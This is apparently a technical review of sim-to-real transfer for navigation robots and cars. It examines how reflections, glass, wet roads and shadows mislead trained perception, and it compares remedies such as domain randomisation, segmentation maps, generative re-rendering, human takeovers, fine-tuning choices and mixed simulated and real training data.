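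In a real arena 8 metres square, the student reached its goal in 80% of 30 runs and the teacher in 37%. Most of the teacher's failures were collisions with objects below the plane of its scanner, so the comparison mainly shows the advantage of seeing an obstacle's full height. It doesn't show that estimated depth is more accurate than a laser, and the estimates became less accurate with distance. The student also swerved from side to side, which Finke and colleagues attribute to processing delay, depth errors and an imperfect model of the robot's motion.

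Estimating depth from a single picture doesn't depend on motion, so the slow movement of a reflection, one cause of errors in optical flow, cannot affect it. But a mirror can look just like a doorway into another room, and clean glass looks like whatever is behind it. The training data could make this worse. Finke and colleagues measured the correct distances with a time-of-flight camera, which times reflected light and so is unreliable on glass. If the camera measured the distance to the shelf behind a pane, fine-tuning would train the network to estimate that distance instead of the distance to the pane. They report no test on glass or mirrors.

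Laser scanners and depth cameras can also miss transparent or reflective surfaces. A laser beam can pass through clean glass and return from the desk behind it, or bounce off a mirror and return from an object elsewhere in the room. The depth camera on the robot that Chua and colleagues tested missed a glass wall. Adding a second sensor does not guarantee a correction. If the laser and the optical flow both track the desk behind the glass, their readings agree but both miss the pane.

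Glass can also delay a robot without causing a collision. In a demonstration by NAVER LABS Europe, people blocked the doorway the robot had chosen. The robot looked for another route, found no way through some glass panels, then turned back and reached its goal through another door.

### Wet roads, shadows and reflective clothing

Cars rarely steer by optical flow alone, so most evidence from road driving concerns other kinds of perception, particularly lane detection. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to render the same roads with and without misleading patterns. These patterns included reflections of low sun on a wet road, reflections of white or yellow streetlights at night, and glare from other vehicles. They trained seven lane-detection networks on clean simulated images and tested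 them on both versions.

Depending on the network, reflections reduced the share of correctly placed lane points by 4.2 to 10.0 percentage points. Whole-lane scores, which account for both missed and false lanes, fell by 8.8 to 17.8 points. Zhang and colleagues name shadows as the most harmful pattern. On average, shadows reduced the share of correctly placed points slightly more than reflections did (7.2 percentage points against 6.9), but reflections reduced whole-lane scores slightly more (13.4 points against 12.8).

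These errors matter when they change how the vehicle or robot steers. Zhang and colleagues mounted a lane detector on a JetBot, a small two-wheeled robot, which drove straight if the lane's centre was between 40% and 60% of the way across the picture and turned otherwise. Suppose the true lane lines are at 20% and 80%, so the centre is at 50%. If the detector marks the edge of a shadow at 55% as the right-hand line, the calculated centre moves to 37.5% and the robot turns. The robot travelled at 0.2 metres per second and made a new decision every half second, so each wrong turn lasted for 10 centimetres.

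On a table-top model of a road, the JetBot completed 80% of its runs without misleading patterns and 22.5% with them. The patterns were shadows and imitation road damage. The completion rate of a second small vehicle, which used large models that combine images and language, fell from 57.5% to 10%. Each figure comes from 40 runs, so the drops are too large to be chance. These runs do not measure the effect of a wet or shiny road.

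The researchers also let two complete driving systems steer a simulated car. With misleading patterns on the road, LMDrive, which uses a language model, strayed more than 28.5 centimetres sideways within 2.5 seconds in 77.5% of cases, compared with 11.25% without them. Some drives ended in collisions. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, hit a wall after misreading tyre marks, and LMDrive left the road at the shadow of a railing. The 77.5% figure combines cases with reflections, shadows, road damage and traffic, so the share due to reflections is unknown. The reflections were also simulated, and real wet asphalt may mislead the networks more or less than CARLA's version.

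In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) recorded real water on roads by driving a car with cameras and a laser scanner up to floods and puddles around Brisbane. The scanner often received no return from most of the water surface. Open space can also produce no return, so a missing return is ambiguous.

Cameras did not reliably detect the water. Malone and colleagues trained a network to mark water in images from one site and tested it at four others. They scored it by dividing the area where the marked and true water overlapped by the total area covered by either. The score was 87% at the training site, on images the network had already seen, but 7 to 31% at the other sites. At one flooded road, the network missed most of the water at a moderate distance and found it only close up, when a fast car might not be able to stop in time.

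It also marked water on dry roads where there were shadows or uneven surfaces. Malone and colleagues warn that such false alarms can make a car brake unnecessarily. Floods also made it harder to recognise a location from a picture. Eight methods matched every dry image to the right place, but their accuracy fell by between 5 and 18 percentage points on average when the road was flooded. A person drove the car throughout, so none of these errors could affect its steering or brakes.

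A test of automatic emergency braking comes closer to linking a reflective material with a collision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, drove three production cars at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit road. According to AutoInformed's *high visibility clothing thwarts crash avoidance systems*, a Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run.

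IIHS could not establish why the Honda and the Mazda failed, but in its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, researcher David Kidd says that the moving reflective strips "probably confounded their sensors". Unlike a wet road or a mirror, the strips send headlight beams straight back towards the car, where they may appear as separate bright lines with no visible person around them.

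## How far can the failures be prevented without real training data?

The strongest evidence against collecting real data comes from *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues, 2025). The study trained one policy design on simulated images and again on real ones, then tested both versions on the same small wheeled robot. The simulation-trained version completed its route in 75% of runs, and the version trained on real recordings in 44%. If that result held everywhere, retraining on real recordings would be unnecessary.

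### The same policy with simulated and with real data

A person first steers the robot along a route while its camera stores a picture about every 1.5 metres. On later runs, the robot follows the route using a policy that receives the six latest camera images and the stored picture of the next place to reach, and outputs five waypoints.

In simulation, the policy learned to copy a program that knew the map and drove the shortest paths through 800 indoor scenes. For the real training, Suomela and colleagues used five public collections of robot recordings, about 1.2 million frames in all. They tested each version of the policy on 21 indoor routes, three times per route. The table shows the share of completed runs.

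| Training data | Open space | Tight manoeuvres | Clutter | All 63 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 1.2 million frames | 43% | 52% | 38% | 44% |
| Simulated, 1.2 million | 57% | 5% | 5% | 22% |
| Simulated, 12 million | 86% | 62% | 76% | 75% |

With equal amounts of data, the policy trained on real recordings did twice as well as the one trained on simulated data, which often cut too close to obstacles and hit them. Simulated data gave better results only when there was ten times as much of it. Suomela and colleagues acknowledge that 12 million real frames might have done as well, but collecting them would take a great deal of labour, while generating more simulated frames takes almost none.

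They think the amount of data matters less than on-policy learning, which means training on the situations the policy itself gets into. They use DAgger, a method from the paper by Ross and colleagues that gave the error bounds for imitation. The half-trained policy drives part of the time, and the expert program records what it would have done at each point. When the policy drifts towards a wall, the training data then include the view from there and the right correction. A simulator can repeat this millions of times, which is impractical with a real robot.

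A second experiment supports this explanation. It compared two policies trained on 12 million simulated frames with the same encoder. The one that only copied the expert's drives succeeded in 87% of simulated runs but 23% of 30 real ones. The one trained with DAgger succeeded in 91% of simulated runs and 80% of real ones. Tests in simulation alone would have shown almost no difference between them. The policy trained on real recordings also failed in ways typical of pure copying, such as spinning on the spot. It received no on-policy corrections, so it is unclear how much they would have raised its 44% success rate.

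The comparison also favours simulation because the simulated scenes were all indoors, like the tests, and the simulated camera had the same field of view as the robot's. The real recordings came from other robots, and some showed off-road driving. The result is good evidence that well-matched simulated data can beat poorly matched real data, but we can't tell from it how the policy would have done if trained on recordings from the test buildings.

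### Real images hidden in the simulated training

The simulation-trained policy used no real data from the task, but it had learned from real images indirectly. Its encoder, Theia, is a small network trained to reproduce the features of five large vision networks, which had learned mostly from real photographs. Suomela and colleagues froze the encoder, so training in the simulator could not change it. The simulated scenes were also scans of real buildings, so photographs of real walls and floors covered their surfaces.

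The choice of encoder mattered about as much as on-policy learning. With a frozen encoder trained only to classify photographs, the policy succeeded in 79% of simulated runs but only 13% of real ones, so training an encoder on real photographs is not enough by itself. The large networks behind Theia were trained on a mixture of tasks, including estimating depth and outlining objects, and their features probably depend less on how a surface is lit or rendered.

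Tests with changed lighting support the same conclusion. Suomela and colleagues took pictures along one easy route under normal indoor light (220 lux) and again under dim light (25 lux), then ran the robot at light levels between the two. Their policy succeeded at every level with either set of pictures. ViNT, an older policy trained on real recordings, failed when the light differed much from the light in the pictures. On four other routes where the light had changed, Suomela and colleagues' policy completed all 12 runs, and three older policies completed none.

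None of these tests targeted reflections. Theia may well produce distinctive features for a polished floor, because ordinary photographs contain many such floors. But the layers that turn features into waypoints were trained only on the simulated scenes. The scans fix highlights to the floor, as the photograph did on the virtual track that Stocco and colleagues built, so the policy was never trained on highlights that shift as the robot moves.

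### Random textures and lights

Domain randomisation requires no real images in principle. Engineers vary textures, lights and other simulator settings at random, so that the real world looks like one more variation. If ξ is a complete list of settings and *L*_ξ(π) is the policy's expected error in a simulator with those settings, training looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[L_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

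A policy that relies on white walls does badly under most simulator settings ξ, so training favours cues that stay reliable when the settings change, such as the line where floor meets wall. Randomizing the settings works if some plausible ξ produces images similar enough to the real ones.

*CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016) was an early demonstration with a drone policy trained only in simulation. Sadeghi and Levine built 12 simulated hallways and used nine for training, with randomly placed lamps and random wall textures that included wood, carpet, metal and glass. The policy divides the image into a 41 by 41 grid, estimates how safe it would be to fly towards each cell, and picks the safest. On a real drone, it flew 164 metres through one university building with 6 collisions. In a second building, with narrower corridors, glossy walls and stronger draughts, it had 4 collisions in 55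 metres.

Sadeghi and Levine tested whether the randomisation itself helped by training networks on different sets of simulated images and having each mark free space in 620 real pictures. The network trained on random textures beat both the one trained on fixed textures and one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a corridor in one of the test buildings, so variety helped more than realism. However, the correct answers came from a depth camera, and such cameras are unreliable on shiny surfaces, so the test is weak evidence about how well the networks handle those surfaces.

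Pouyanfar, Saleem and colleagues tested a version for cars in *ROADS* (2019), with Volkswagen's research laboratory in California taking part. They had people drive through a crude simulated world with cubes, cylinders and spheres as obstacles, and trained a network to copy the steering. They randomised one thing at a time and tested each resulting network for 20 minutes in a more realistic simulator.

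| Randomised in training | Collisions | Times off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 11 |
| Road texture | 20 | 1 |
| Shadows | 23 | 1 |
| Brightness of the light | 13 | 1 |
| Colour and texture of objects | 6 | 4 |
| All of these, plus terrain and object size | 5 | 0 |

Training with random road textures and shadows kept the car on the road, but it hit more obstacles. Pouyanfar and colleagues explain that the network trained on random road textures confused objects with the texture of the road. Randomising the obstacles as well largely removed the problem in this simulator. The parcel robot faces the same trade-off. If it learns to ignore bright patches on the floor, it will drive over a lamp's reflection, but perhaps also into a white carton.

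The fully randomised network drew a correct path on 58% of real photographs from a car park and 73% of those from KITTI, compared with 19% and 12% without randomisation. The networks were tested only in open loop and never drove a real car.

### Why a random texture is not a reflection

The drone in *CAD2RL* eventually flew into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind the drone. Sadeghi and Levine attribute the crash to the lack of any such structure in training, although glass was one of their random wall textures.

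A texture assigns a colour to each point of a surface. For a point *s* on a matte wall, the brightness in the picture is proportional to

$$B_{\text{matte}} = \rho(s)\,E(s)$$

where ρ is the share of light that the point reflects and *E* is the light falling on it. The position of the camera does not appear. For a mirror, it does:

$$B_{\text{mirror}} = k\,L\big(s,\, r(c,s)\big)$$

Here *c* is the camera's position, *r* is the direction from which light must arrive at *s* to bounce into the camera, *L* is the light arriving from there, and *k* is the share that the mirror reflects. Randomising ρ can give the linoleum any pattern, including a row of bright rectangles, but those rectangles stay fixed to the floor, so they have the same optical flow as the floor, whereas a lamp's reflection moves more slowly.

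An engineer could paste a photograph of a corridor onto a simulated wall. In a single frame, the wall would look much like a mirror, but as the robot approached, the photograph would expand in view as a flat wall does. A policy that acts on image motion would learn to stop at such walls but would still drive into real mirrors.

To produce a true reflection, the renderer has to use ray tracing, which follows each line of sight from the camera to the shiny surface and on to whatever it hits next. Faster methods get some reflections wrong. Some look up reflections in a stored panorama, which treats the room as infinitely far away, so the reflected lamps would stand still as a robot drove straight ahead. Others reuse what is already in the picture, so they leave out a ceiling lamp above the frame. With ray tracing, randomising the shininess of floors and walls creates varied and correct reflections,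 because ξ now includes the setting that was missing.

Even correct reflections may not be enough. Training on Wen and colleagues' synthetic images of glass and metal only slightly reduced RAFT's errors on transparent surfaces. A driving policy has an easier task than a flow network like RAFT, since it only needs to detect whether the way is clear. But no published experiment seems to test whether training on ray-traced images prevents collisions with real glass or mirrors.

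### Hiding the picture behind an abstraction

Another approach gives the policy a segmentation map instead of the camera image. If the segmentation network labels the polished linoleum as floor, reflections included, the policy receives the same map as it would for a matte floor and keeps driving.

In a classic example, Müller and colleagues trained driving policies in the CARLA simulator and tested them on a real truck. In CARLA, policies that used colour images and had trained only in clear weather completed no drives under clouds after rain. Training in 12 kinds of weather helped somewhat, and using a map of the road instead of colour images helped more. In 11 short real drives, the best policy using colour images succeeded in 27%. The policy using the map succeeded in 82%, and in all of them when training also included random changes in colour and brightness.

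Most of the transfer happened in the segmentation network, which needed real data. Müller and colleagues scored several versions of the network by how much the regions it marked overlapped with the true ones. A version trained in simulation scored 97.5% on simulated images and 56.7% on real ones. The version trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of more than 20,000 labelled street scenes, scored 92.2% on simulated images and 87.4% on real ones. A version trained on 70 pictures from the same urban area as the test images scored 77.4% on the real ones. The large, varied public collection was therefore more useful than a few local pictures, though accuracy still dropped in complex lighting.

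Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, brought this approach to a full-size Ford van. A network trained on Cityscapes labels the image from one front camera. Software then projects the labels onto a map of the ground as seen from above, and the policy, trained in CARLA, acts on that map. It outputs a speed and a path curvature κ instead of a steering command. For a vehicle with wheelbase *L*, a simple formula gives the angle of the front wheels:

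$$\delta = \arctan(L\kappa)$$

The policy was trained for a million steps with perfect maps, then for half a million with maps made from simulated camera images, so that it would adapt to the errors in those maps. Moving to another vehicle requires new measurements, which took about 30 minutes, but no new training.

The van succeeded in 18 of 20 trials following another car, 16 of 20 avoiding a stationary obstacle and 15 of 20 at a stop sign. A second policy, trained with a different reward but using the same maps and controls, succeeded in 14, 5 and 2. The abstraction therefore lets a policy run on a real road but doesn't ensure that it drives well. Huang and colleagues call this work a proof of concept. The trials took place at one site on one day, at no more than 15 kilometres per hour, with a safety driver and a route recorded beforehand.

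Harder tests in CARLA gave much lower figures. The policy completed 57% of routes in its training town with perfect maps and direct control of the car. It completed 27% there with the camera-based maps and the new controls, and between 0 and 10% with the same setup in four unfamiliar towns. The original policy also failed in those four towns, so the cause there was too little variety in training.

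The projection adds an error of its own on a wet road. It assumes that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground, so a camera at height *h* places a pixel seen at an angle θ below the horizon at a distance

$$d = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

If the van's camera is 1.7 metres above the road and a car 9 metres ahead has tail lights at 0.85 metres, the reflection of those lights appears on the asphalt 9 × 1.7 / (1.7 + 0.85) = 6 metres ahead. If the segmentation network labels the reflection as part of a vehicle, the map shows a vehicle 3 metres too close. Glass leads to the opposite error. When the network labels the floor visible behind a glass door as floor, the map shows an open path, and the policy can't detect the door from a handle or a smear because it doesn't receive the camera image.

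Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the policy's total reward on the real vehicle. They subtract three losses from the reward in simulation: one for segmentation errors, one for imprecise control, and one for any remaining shift in what the policy observes. The last of these is

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta_{\text{obs}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*R*_max is the largest reward or penalty for one step, γ is the factor by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay, and δ_obs is the largest difference between the probability of any set of observations in training and its probability in reality. With the paper's γ of 0.98, the bound on the loss is 5,000 *R*_max δ_obs. But the total reward always lies between −50 and 50 times *R*_max, so it can't fall by more than 100 *R*_max. The bound therefore guarantees nothing once δ_obs reaches 0.02, which happens if 2% of real maps contain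 an error that never occurred in training, such as a reflected tail light marked as a vehicle.

### Re-rendering simulated frames with a video model

NVIDIA has tried to make simulated images look real. Its tutorial, *Cosmos Transfer Sim2Real for Robotics Navigation Tasks* (Dzhumamuratova, Rabeti and colleagues), starts from the training data of X-Mobility, a navigation policy that steers using a front camera and a rough route. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recorded those data for *X-MOBILITY* in four simulated warehouses with random textures and layouts. The robot moved at random in 160,000 frames, which teach the network how its view changes with its actions. A conventional planner drove the robot in another 100,000 frames, and the policy learns to copy the planner.

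Dzhumamuratova and colleagues then ran the images through Cosmos Transfer, a generative video model that produces a new video from an existing one, to vary the lighting, the materials and the look of the obstacles. To keep objects in place, they guided the model with the simulator's segmentation at full weight (1.0) and the outlines in the original video at a weight of 0.3. They could therefore reuse the original paths, commands and object labels for the new frames. They mixed old and new frames 1:1, which doubled the set from 260,000 to 520,000 frames. They then trained the policy on the mixture and tested it on a real wheeled robot.

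| Training data | Success on the real robot | Trip time divided by success rate | Average angular acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | 54% | 58.1 s | 0.453 rad/s² |
| Original and re-rendered | 91% | 25.5 s | 0.606 rad/s² |

The retrained robot avoided a transparent box and a thin grey pole on a grey floor, both of which the original had hit. It also coped better with dim light and narrow gaps. In simulation the two versions did about equally well.

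The baseline already used random textures and a DINOv2 encoder, which was pretrained on a huge collection of images and is one of the five networks behind Theia. Even with both remedies, the robot failed in nearly half its real runs.

These figures come from NVIDIA, which makes the simulator, the video model and the policy. The tutorial does not give the number of trials, and a difference of this size could be luck with ten runs per version, though not with a hundred. The second column also exaggerates the new version's improvement, because dividing trip time by the success rate counts the higher success a second time. Multiplying by the success rate gives average trips of about 31 and 23 seconds, a reduction of a quarter rather than the 56% stated in the tutorial's summary. The robot also turned less smoothly with the new version, with angular acceleration up by a third.

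A more serious problem is that NVIDIA didn't control for the amount of data or training. The new version trained on twice as many frames with the same number of passes, so it also trained for twice as long. Suomela and colleagues raised success from 22% to 75% with ten times as much ordinary simulated data. Another 260,000 frames straight from the simulator might have produced part of NVIDIA's gain, and without that comparison nobody can tell how much came from the realistic look.

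### Can generated video teach a policy about reflections?

The transparent box is the most encouraging case for glass. One plausible explanation is that the video model gave the same obstacle many different materials while the correct path still led around it, so the policy learned to rely on outlines and on where an object meets the floor. A box has plenty of both cues, but a clean glass door that fills the end of a corridor has only its frame. The tutorial does not test such a door.

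Reflections on the floor are harder to generate correctly. The segmentation marks which pixels are floor, and the outlines mark where edges were in the original frame. Neither gives the height of a ceiling lamp outside the picture, which determines where its reflection belongs and how fast it moves. The video model is trained to produce plausible video, and nothing in this procedure ensures that reflections follow the law of reflection. It may generate a streak of light that stays fixed to the floor or drifts at the wrong speed. There seems to be no published measurement of how often this happens.

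The harm from an inaccurate reflection depends on whether the policy uses single frames or the motion between them. A policy that relies mostly on single frames may still benefit from the video, because a bright streak in roughly the right place, paired with the command to drive on, trains it not to brake for shine. For a policy that acts on optical flow, the same video could be worse than one with a matte floor, because it trains the policy on a false relation between motion and depth.

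Reusing the old labels is also risky because the video model may turn a dull patch of floor into something that looks like a carton. The recorded command would still lead straight over it, and the policy would learn to drive into cartons. Dzhumamuratova and colleagues state that the full segmentation weight preserves the geometry exactly, but they report no check of the generated frames. A simple check would be to have the video model re-render a ray-traced corridor with a polished floor, where the true motion of every reflection is known, and compare the result with the original.

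## How is a model retrained on real data, and how much does it recover?

Retraining on real data can turn a policy that soon crashes into one that drives well, but it can also make the policy worse. In *Generalization through Simulation*, Kang, Belkhale and colleagues (2019) retrained a simulation-trained policy in two ways, using the same hour of real flight with a palm-sized drone. After they fine-tuned the policy, the drone typically hit something within about 6 seconds, sooner than before. The drone flew the full length of an unfamiliar hallway when they instead kept the policy's vision layers and trained new control layers.

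In most projects, engineers record where the model fails and obtain the right response for those situations. They then decide which layers to change and how much simulated data to keep, retrain the model, and test it again.

### Finding out where the model fails

Suppose the parcel robot fails in 40 of 100 real runs, and 30 of those failures happen in the evening on the polished part of the floor. Another day of recordings from the carpeted part would then help little. *Physical AI* recommends breaking results down by condition in this way. If failures cluster under certain lights or on certain materials, it recommends comparing the output of the real and simulated sensors in the same situation.

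Counting failures can also show which part of the model to retrain. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, kept its lane and followed the car ahead in tests but could not turn at intersections. Steering failures were 2.5 to 3.8 times as common as frontal collisions. The retraining therefore changed only the path the car steers along, and the original model and a set of fixed rules still controlled its speed.

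More data can't help if the camera doesn't cover the relevant area or the command arrives too late, so the procedure in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* checks for both problems before any fine-tuning.

### Obtaining the right responses

Unlike a simulator, a real recording cannot supply the right response for every frame. The simplest solution is for a person to drive the route while the vehicle records the images and controls. But a good driver rarely strays towards the wall, so these recordings lack on-policy corrections, which are the right responses to situations the model's own driving leads to. Suomela and colleagues consider these corrections a key advantage of simulation.

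Takeovers fill this gap. The policy drives, and a person takes control when it goes wrong, so the recordings include situations that the policy itself gets into. *DTCCL* (2025), which concerns autonomous buses, treats each takeover as a particularly valuable training example and defines the set of them as

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{dis}} = \{(s_t, a_t) \mid a_t \neq \pi(s_t),\ \text{takeover at } t\}$$

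where *s*ₜ is the situation at time *t*, *a*ₜ is what the driver did and π(*s*ₜ) is what the policy would have done.

People react late, however, so the training labels include some of the model's mistakes. The driving model in *Improving While Deployed* (2026) plans six seconds ahead. For a frame recorded two seconds before a takeover, the next six seconds contain two seconds of the model's mistake and four of the driver's correction. Training on this path would teach the model to make the mistake first. The method therefore generates extra versions of the path in which the correction starts half a second earlier, a full second earlier, and so on. At 50 kilometres per hour, each half-second gives the car another 7 metres in which to react. The method also considers alternative paths from the model's own plans, since an earlier correction does not suit every case.

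Some takeovers are not caused by the policy. *DRARL* (2025), which uses takeovers from robotaxis, changes the policy only if it finds a reason for the takeover that is connected with the policy. It then trains the policy on imagined variations of the case, because a single takeover provides very little to learn from. A different survey, also called *Physical AI*, stresses that the log must show whether the person or the policy was in control at each moment. It also warns that fewer takeovers don't mean a better policy if failures have increased.

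Takeovers can also train a driving policy from scratch. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle started with an untrained policy, which drove almost at random for the first 10,000 steps and needed frequent takeovers. By 80,000 steps, it completed its training route on its own. The policy wasn't trained in simulation first, so this result doesn't show how well takeovers repair a simulation-trained model.

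A small robot can also label its own data by crashing. The drone that Kang and colleagues used weighs 27 grams, and each step of its flight received a reward of 0, or −1 if it hit something. A collision with a clean glass pane produces a correct label even if the camera and the depth sensor both missed the pane. A car can't collect labels this way, so it has to learn from a driver who brakes in time.

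### Choosing which layers to change

A policy π applies an encoder *g* to an image *x* and its remaining layers *h* to the result, so π(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)).

Full fine-tuning starts from the values learned in simulation and adjusts every parameter of both parts. This gives the model the most freedom to adapt, but also lets it memorise the real recordings when there are only a few.

If the encoder *g* is frozen, retraining changes only *h*. This protects the visual features that the model learned from a far larger variety of scenes, but retraining cannot add missing features. If *g*(*x*₁) = *g*(*x*₂) for a reflected lamp *x*₁ and a white carton *x*₂, the policy gives the same command for both, whatever *h* is. More recordings of the polished floor would not help this robot until its engineers unfroze the encoder.

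LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps a large weight matrix *W* as it is and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, it contains a million numbers. With a 1,000 by 8 *B* and an 8 by 1,000 *A*, training changes only the 16,000 numbers in *B* and *A*. LoRA therefore needs much less memory, and it limits how much training can change the original model.

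Another method is to train the last layer alone first, then the whole network. A new last layer makes large errors at the start. If the encoder is trained at the same time, its useful features also change to compensate for those errors. Training the last layer first reduces this problem.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* compares a frozen encoder with one that adapts during fine-tuning. The experiment used ReCogDrive, a driving model that combines images and language, on real recordings, with and without cropping the images to 60% of their width and height. Fine-tuning used LoRA for the language part. With the encoder frozen, the cropped version still had larger errors on turns than the uncropped version. The gap was 43% of the improvement that fine-tuning had given the uncropped version. When the encoder could adapt, the gap was 19% and 21% in two training runs, small enough in each to be chance.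 The frozen encoder was therefore probably the main obstacle, at least in this open-loop test.

When a policy uses optical flow as input, engineers can also retrain the network that estimates the flow. Wen and colleagues retrained one on synthetic images, but this reduced its errors on glass only slightly.

### Choosing how much simulated data to keep

Real recordings usually come from a few places, so a model trained only on them may forget what it learned elsewhere. Joint training uses both kinds of data at once and minimises

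$$L(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{sim}}(\pi_\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{real}}(\pi_\theta)$$

where α is the share of simulated examples. The best share can be surprisingly high. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), a humanoid robot learned to pick up and place a cup, and 99% simulated data worked best. Shares of 99.5% and 99.9% lowered its success rate from 95% to as little as 60%. At 99%, one example in a hundred is real, and at 99.9% only one in a thousand, so the real data presumably had too little influence. The simulated camera also had to match the real one. With a misaligned camera, success fell from 95% to 70%.

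Simulated data helps most when real data is scarce. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) tested this with a robot arm. With 10 real demonstrations, adding simulated data raised the arm's successes from 2 to 14 in 20 trials. With 50, it raised successes from 10 to 19. With the largest real set, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials without simulated data. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) reports an increase from 52% to 86% after adding about 1,500 simulated runs to 100 real demonstrations. The gains were largest in conditions the real data did not cover.

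These comparisons measure how much simulated data improves a model trained on real data. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) also measures the reverse. A robot arm had to put a mug on a coffee maker. One policy succeeded in 40.0% of trials after training on 150 real demonstrations, 53.3% after 1,000 computer-generated ones, and 86.7% after both. Adding real demonstrations to the generated ones therefore raised the success rate by 33 percentage points. A larger model, fine-tuned with LoRA, gained nothing from the combination and stayed at about 73%. The paper suggests that LoRA may have restricted it too much, but the two models differ in many other ways.

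The evidence for road driving comes from benchmarks. In *SimScale* (2025), adding simulated versions of 10,000 real scenes raised a combined driving score by 22.4% with one encoder and 12.1% with a stronger one. The gains remained substantial with up to 100,000 real scenes.

Engineers can also preserve old skills by training the new model to reproduce the old model's plans. *LaWanle* (2026) does this on ordinary frames from human driving, which make up some of the 128 examples in each training batch.

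An early experiment with mixed data shows that accuracy scores can mislead. In *Bridging the Reality Gap* (2020), Gamal, Rameshbabu and colleagues trained a radio-controlled car to follow a lane marked with white tape. They kept a third of their 30,000 real images and added increasing numbers of simulated ones. Accuracy rose from 82% to 95% for a network that had already learned a similar task, and from 77% to 93% for one trained from scratch. But a network trained only in simulation scored even higher in the same evaluation, although it could not drive on the real track. The test images evidently weren't all real, so the rise in accuracy is weak evidence of better real driving. The researchers report that networks trained on both kinds of data drove both in simulation and on the real track, but they give no success rates.

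### What an hour of real flight recovered

Kang and colleagues first used reinforcement learning in 16 scanned indoor environments, collecting 17 million simulated steps. Their simulated drone was little more than a moving camera and did not drift, but the real one drifted a lot. They then had the simulation-trained policy fly the real drone in one university hallway for an hour, collecting 14,000 steps. They tested each version in a different hallway, with five flights of up to 86 seconds at 0.3 metres per second.

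| Version | Median time to collision | Share of hallway flown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 16.5 s | 19% |
| Simulation, then all layers fine-tuned | 6.0 s | 7% |
| Simulation, then fine-tuned with vision layers frozen | 6.5 s | 8% |
| Real flight only | 7.8 s | 9% |
| Hybrid: vision layers from simulation, new control layers from real flight | 85.8 s | 100% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning shortened the typical flight, but flight times varied widely. With the vision layers frozen, the middle half of the times spanned 66.5 seconds, so at least one of the five flights must have lasted more than a minute.

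Kang and colleagues attribute the poor results of fine-tuning to the way the original policy learns. It uses a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. Training moves this estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the Q-function's own estimate for the next step. An error in one estimate therefore spreads to others. Millions of steps can correct these errors, but an hour of flight may not.

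The hybrid avoids the problem by predicting collisions directly. Its new control layers *G* receive the features of the current images *s*ₜ and a planned sequence of 12 turns, **A**ₜ, which covers the next three seconds. They learn to predict the 12 rewards *R*ₜ that followed in the real recordings:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \big\|G_\theta(s_t, \mathbf{A}_t) - R_t\big\|^2$$

In flight, the software compares many possible sequences, picks the one with the best predicted total, carries out its first turn and starts again.

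Neither half of the hybrid was enough by itself. The version trained only on real flight used the same kind of prediction but had to learn vision from data collected in a single hallway. The fine-tuned version with frozen vision layers had the same vision but kept the Q-function. The source of the vision layers also affected flight time. The median flight lasted 21.0 seconds when Kang and colleagues took the layers from a network trained to compress and reconstruct simulated images, and 9.5 seconds when the layers had been trained to classify photographs.

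Kang and colleagues froze the hybrid's simulation-trained vision layers to prevent it from memorising its one real hallway. They did not test a hybrid whose vision layers could adapt, so the experiment doesn't show that freezing them was necessary.

On harder tasks, the hybrid succeeded in four of five flights with its camera tilted down 20 degrees, four of five in a zigzag hallway, and three of five in a curved hallway with varying light. The simulation-only version failed in all of them.

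In the curved hallway, the hybrid sometimes flew into a glass door. Kang and colleagues report these collisions in 30% of trials, but 30% of five flights is not a whole number, so the exact number is uncertain. They attribute the collisions to the lack of glass doors in the hour of real flight and to the simulator, where the drone could fly through many of them. The simulator therefore did not penalise the policy for flying through those doors. They expect more real data to help. But if the frozen vision layers had learned to ignore glass, the new control layers would receive little information about it, however many doors the drone hit.

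### Practising among real photographs

A robot can also train on real images without moving. In *Visual Navigation in Real-World Indoor Environments Using End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulhánek, Derner and Babuška (2021) first trained a policy in simulated offices with random furniture and lighting. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, then photographed a real office from points 20 centimetres apart, facing four directions at each. During fine-tuning, the policy chose a move and the software showed it a photograph from the new position. The policy could learn from its own mistakes on real images without a person labelling them or the robot risking a collision.

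The TurtleBot then had to find the place shown in a goal picture and stop within 30 centimetres of it, facing roughly the right way. It succeeded in 26 of 30 real runs, only slightly fewer than the policy's 28 successes on the same 30 tasks among the photographs.

Kulhánek and colleagues did not run the policy on the robot before fine-tuning, so their results can't show how much performance the real images recovered. In 1,000 tests using the photographs, policies pre-trained in simulation succeeded in 93.6% of cases, compared with 88.3% for policies without that pre-training. Training on the photographs alone was therefore enough to reach most of the final performance. The task was easier than ordinary driving, because the robot moved only along a grid in a single room that it had already photographed.

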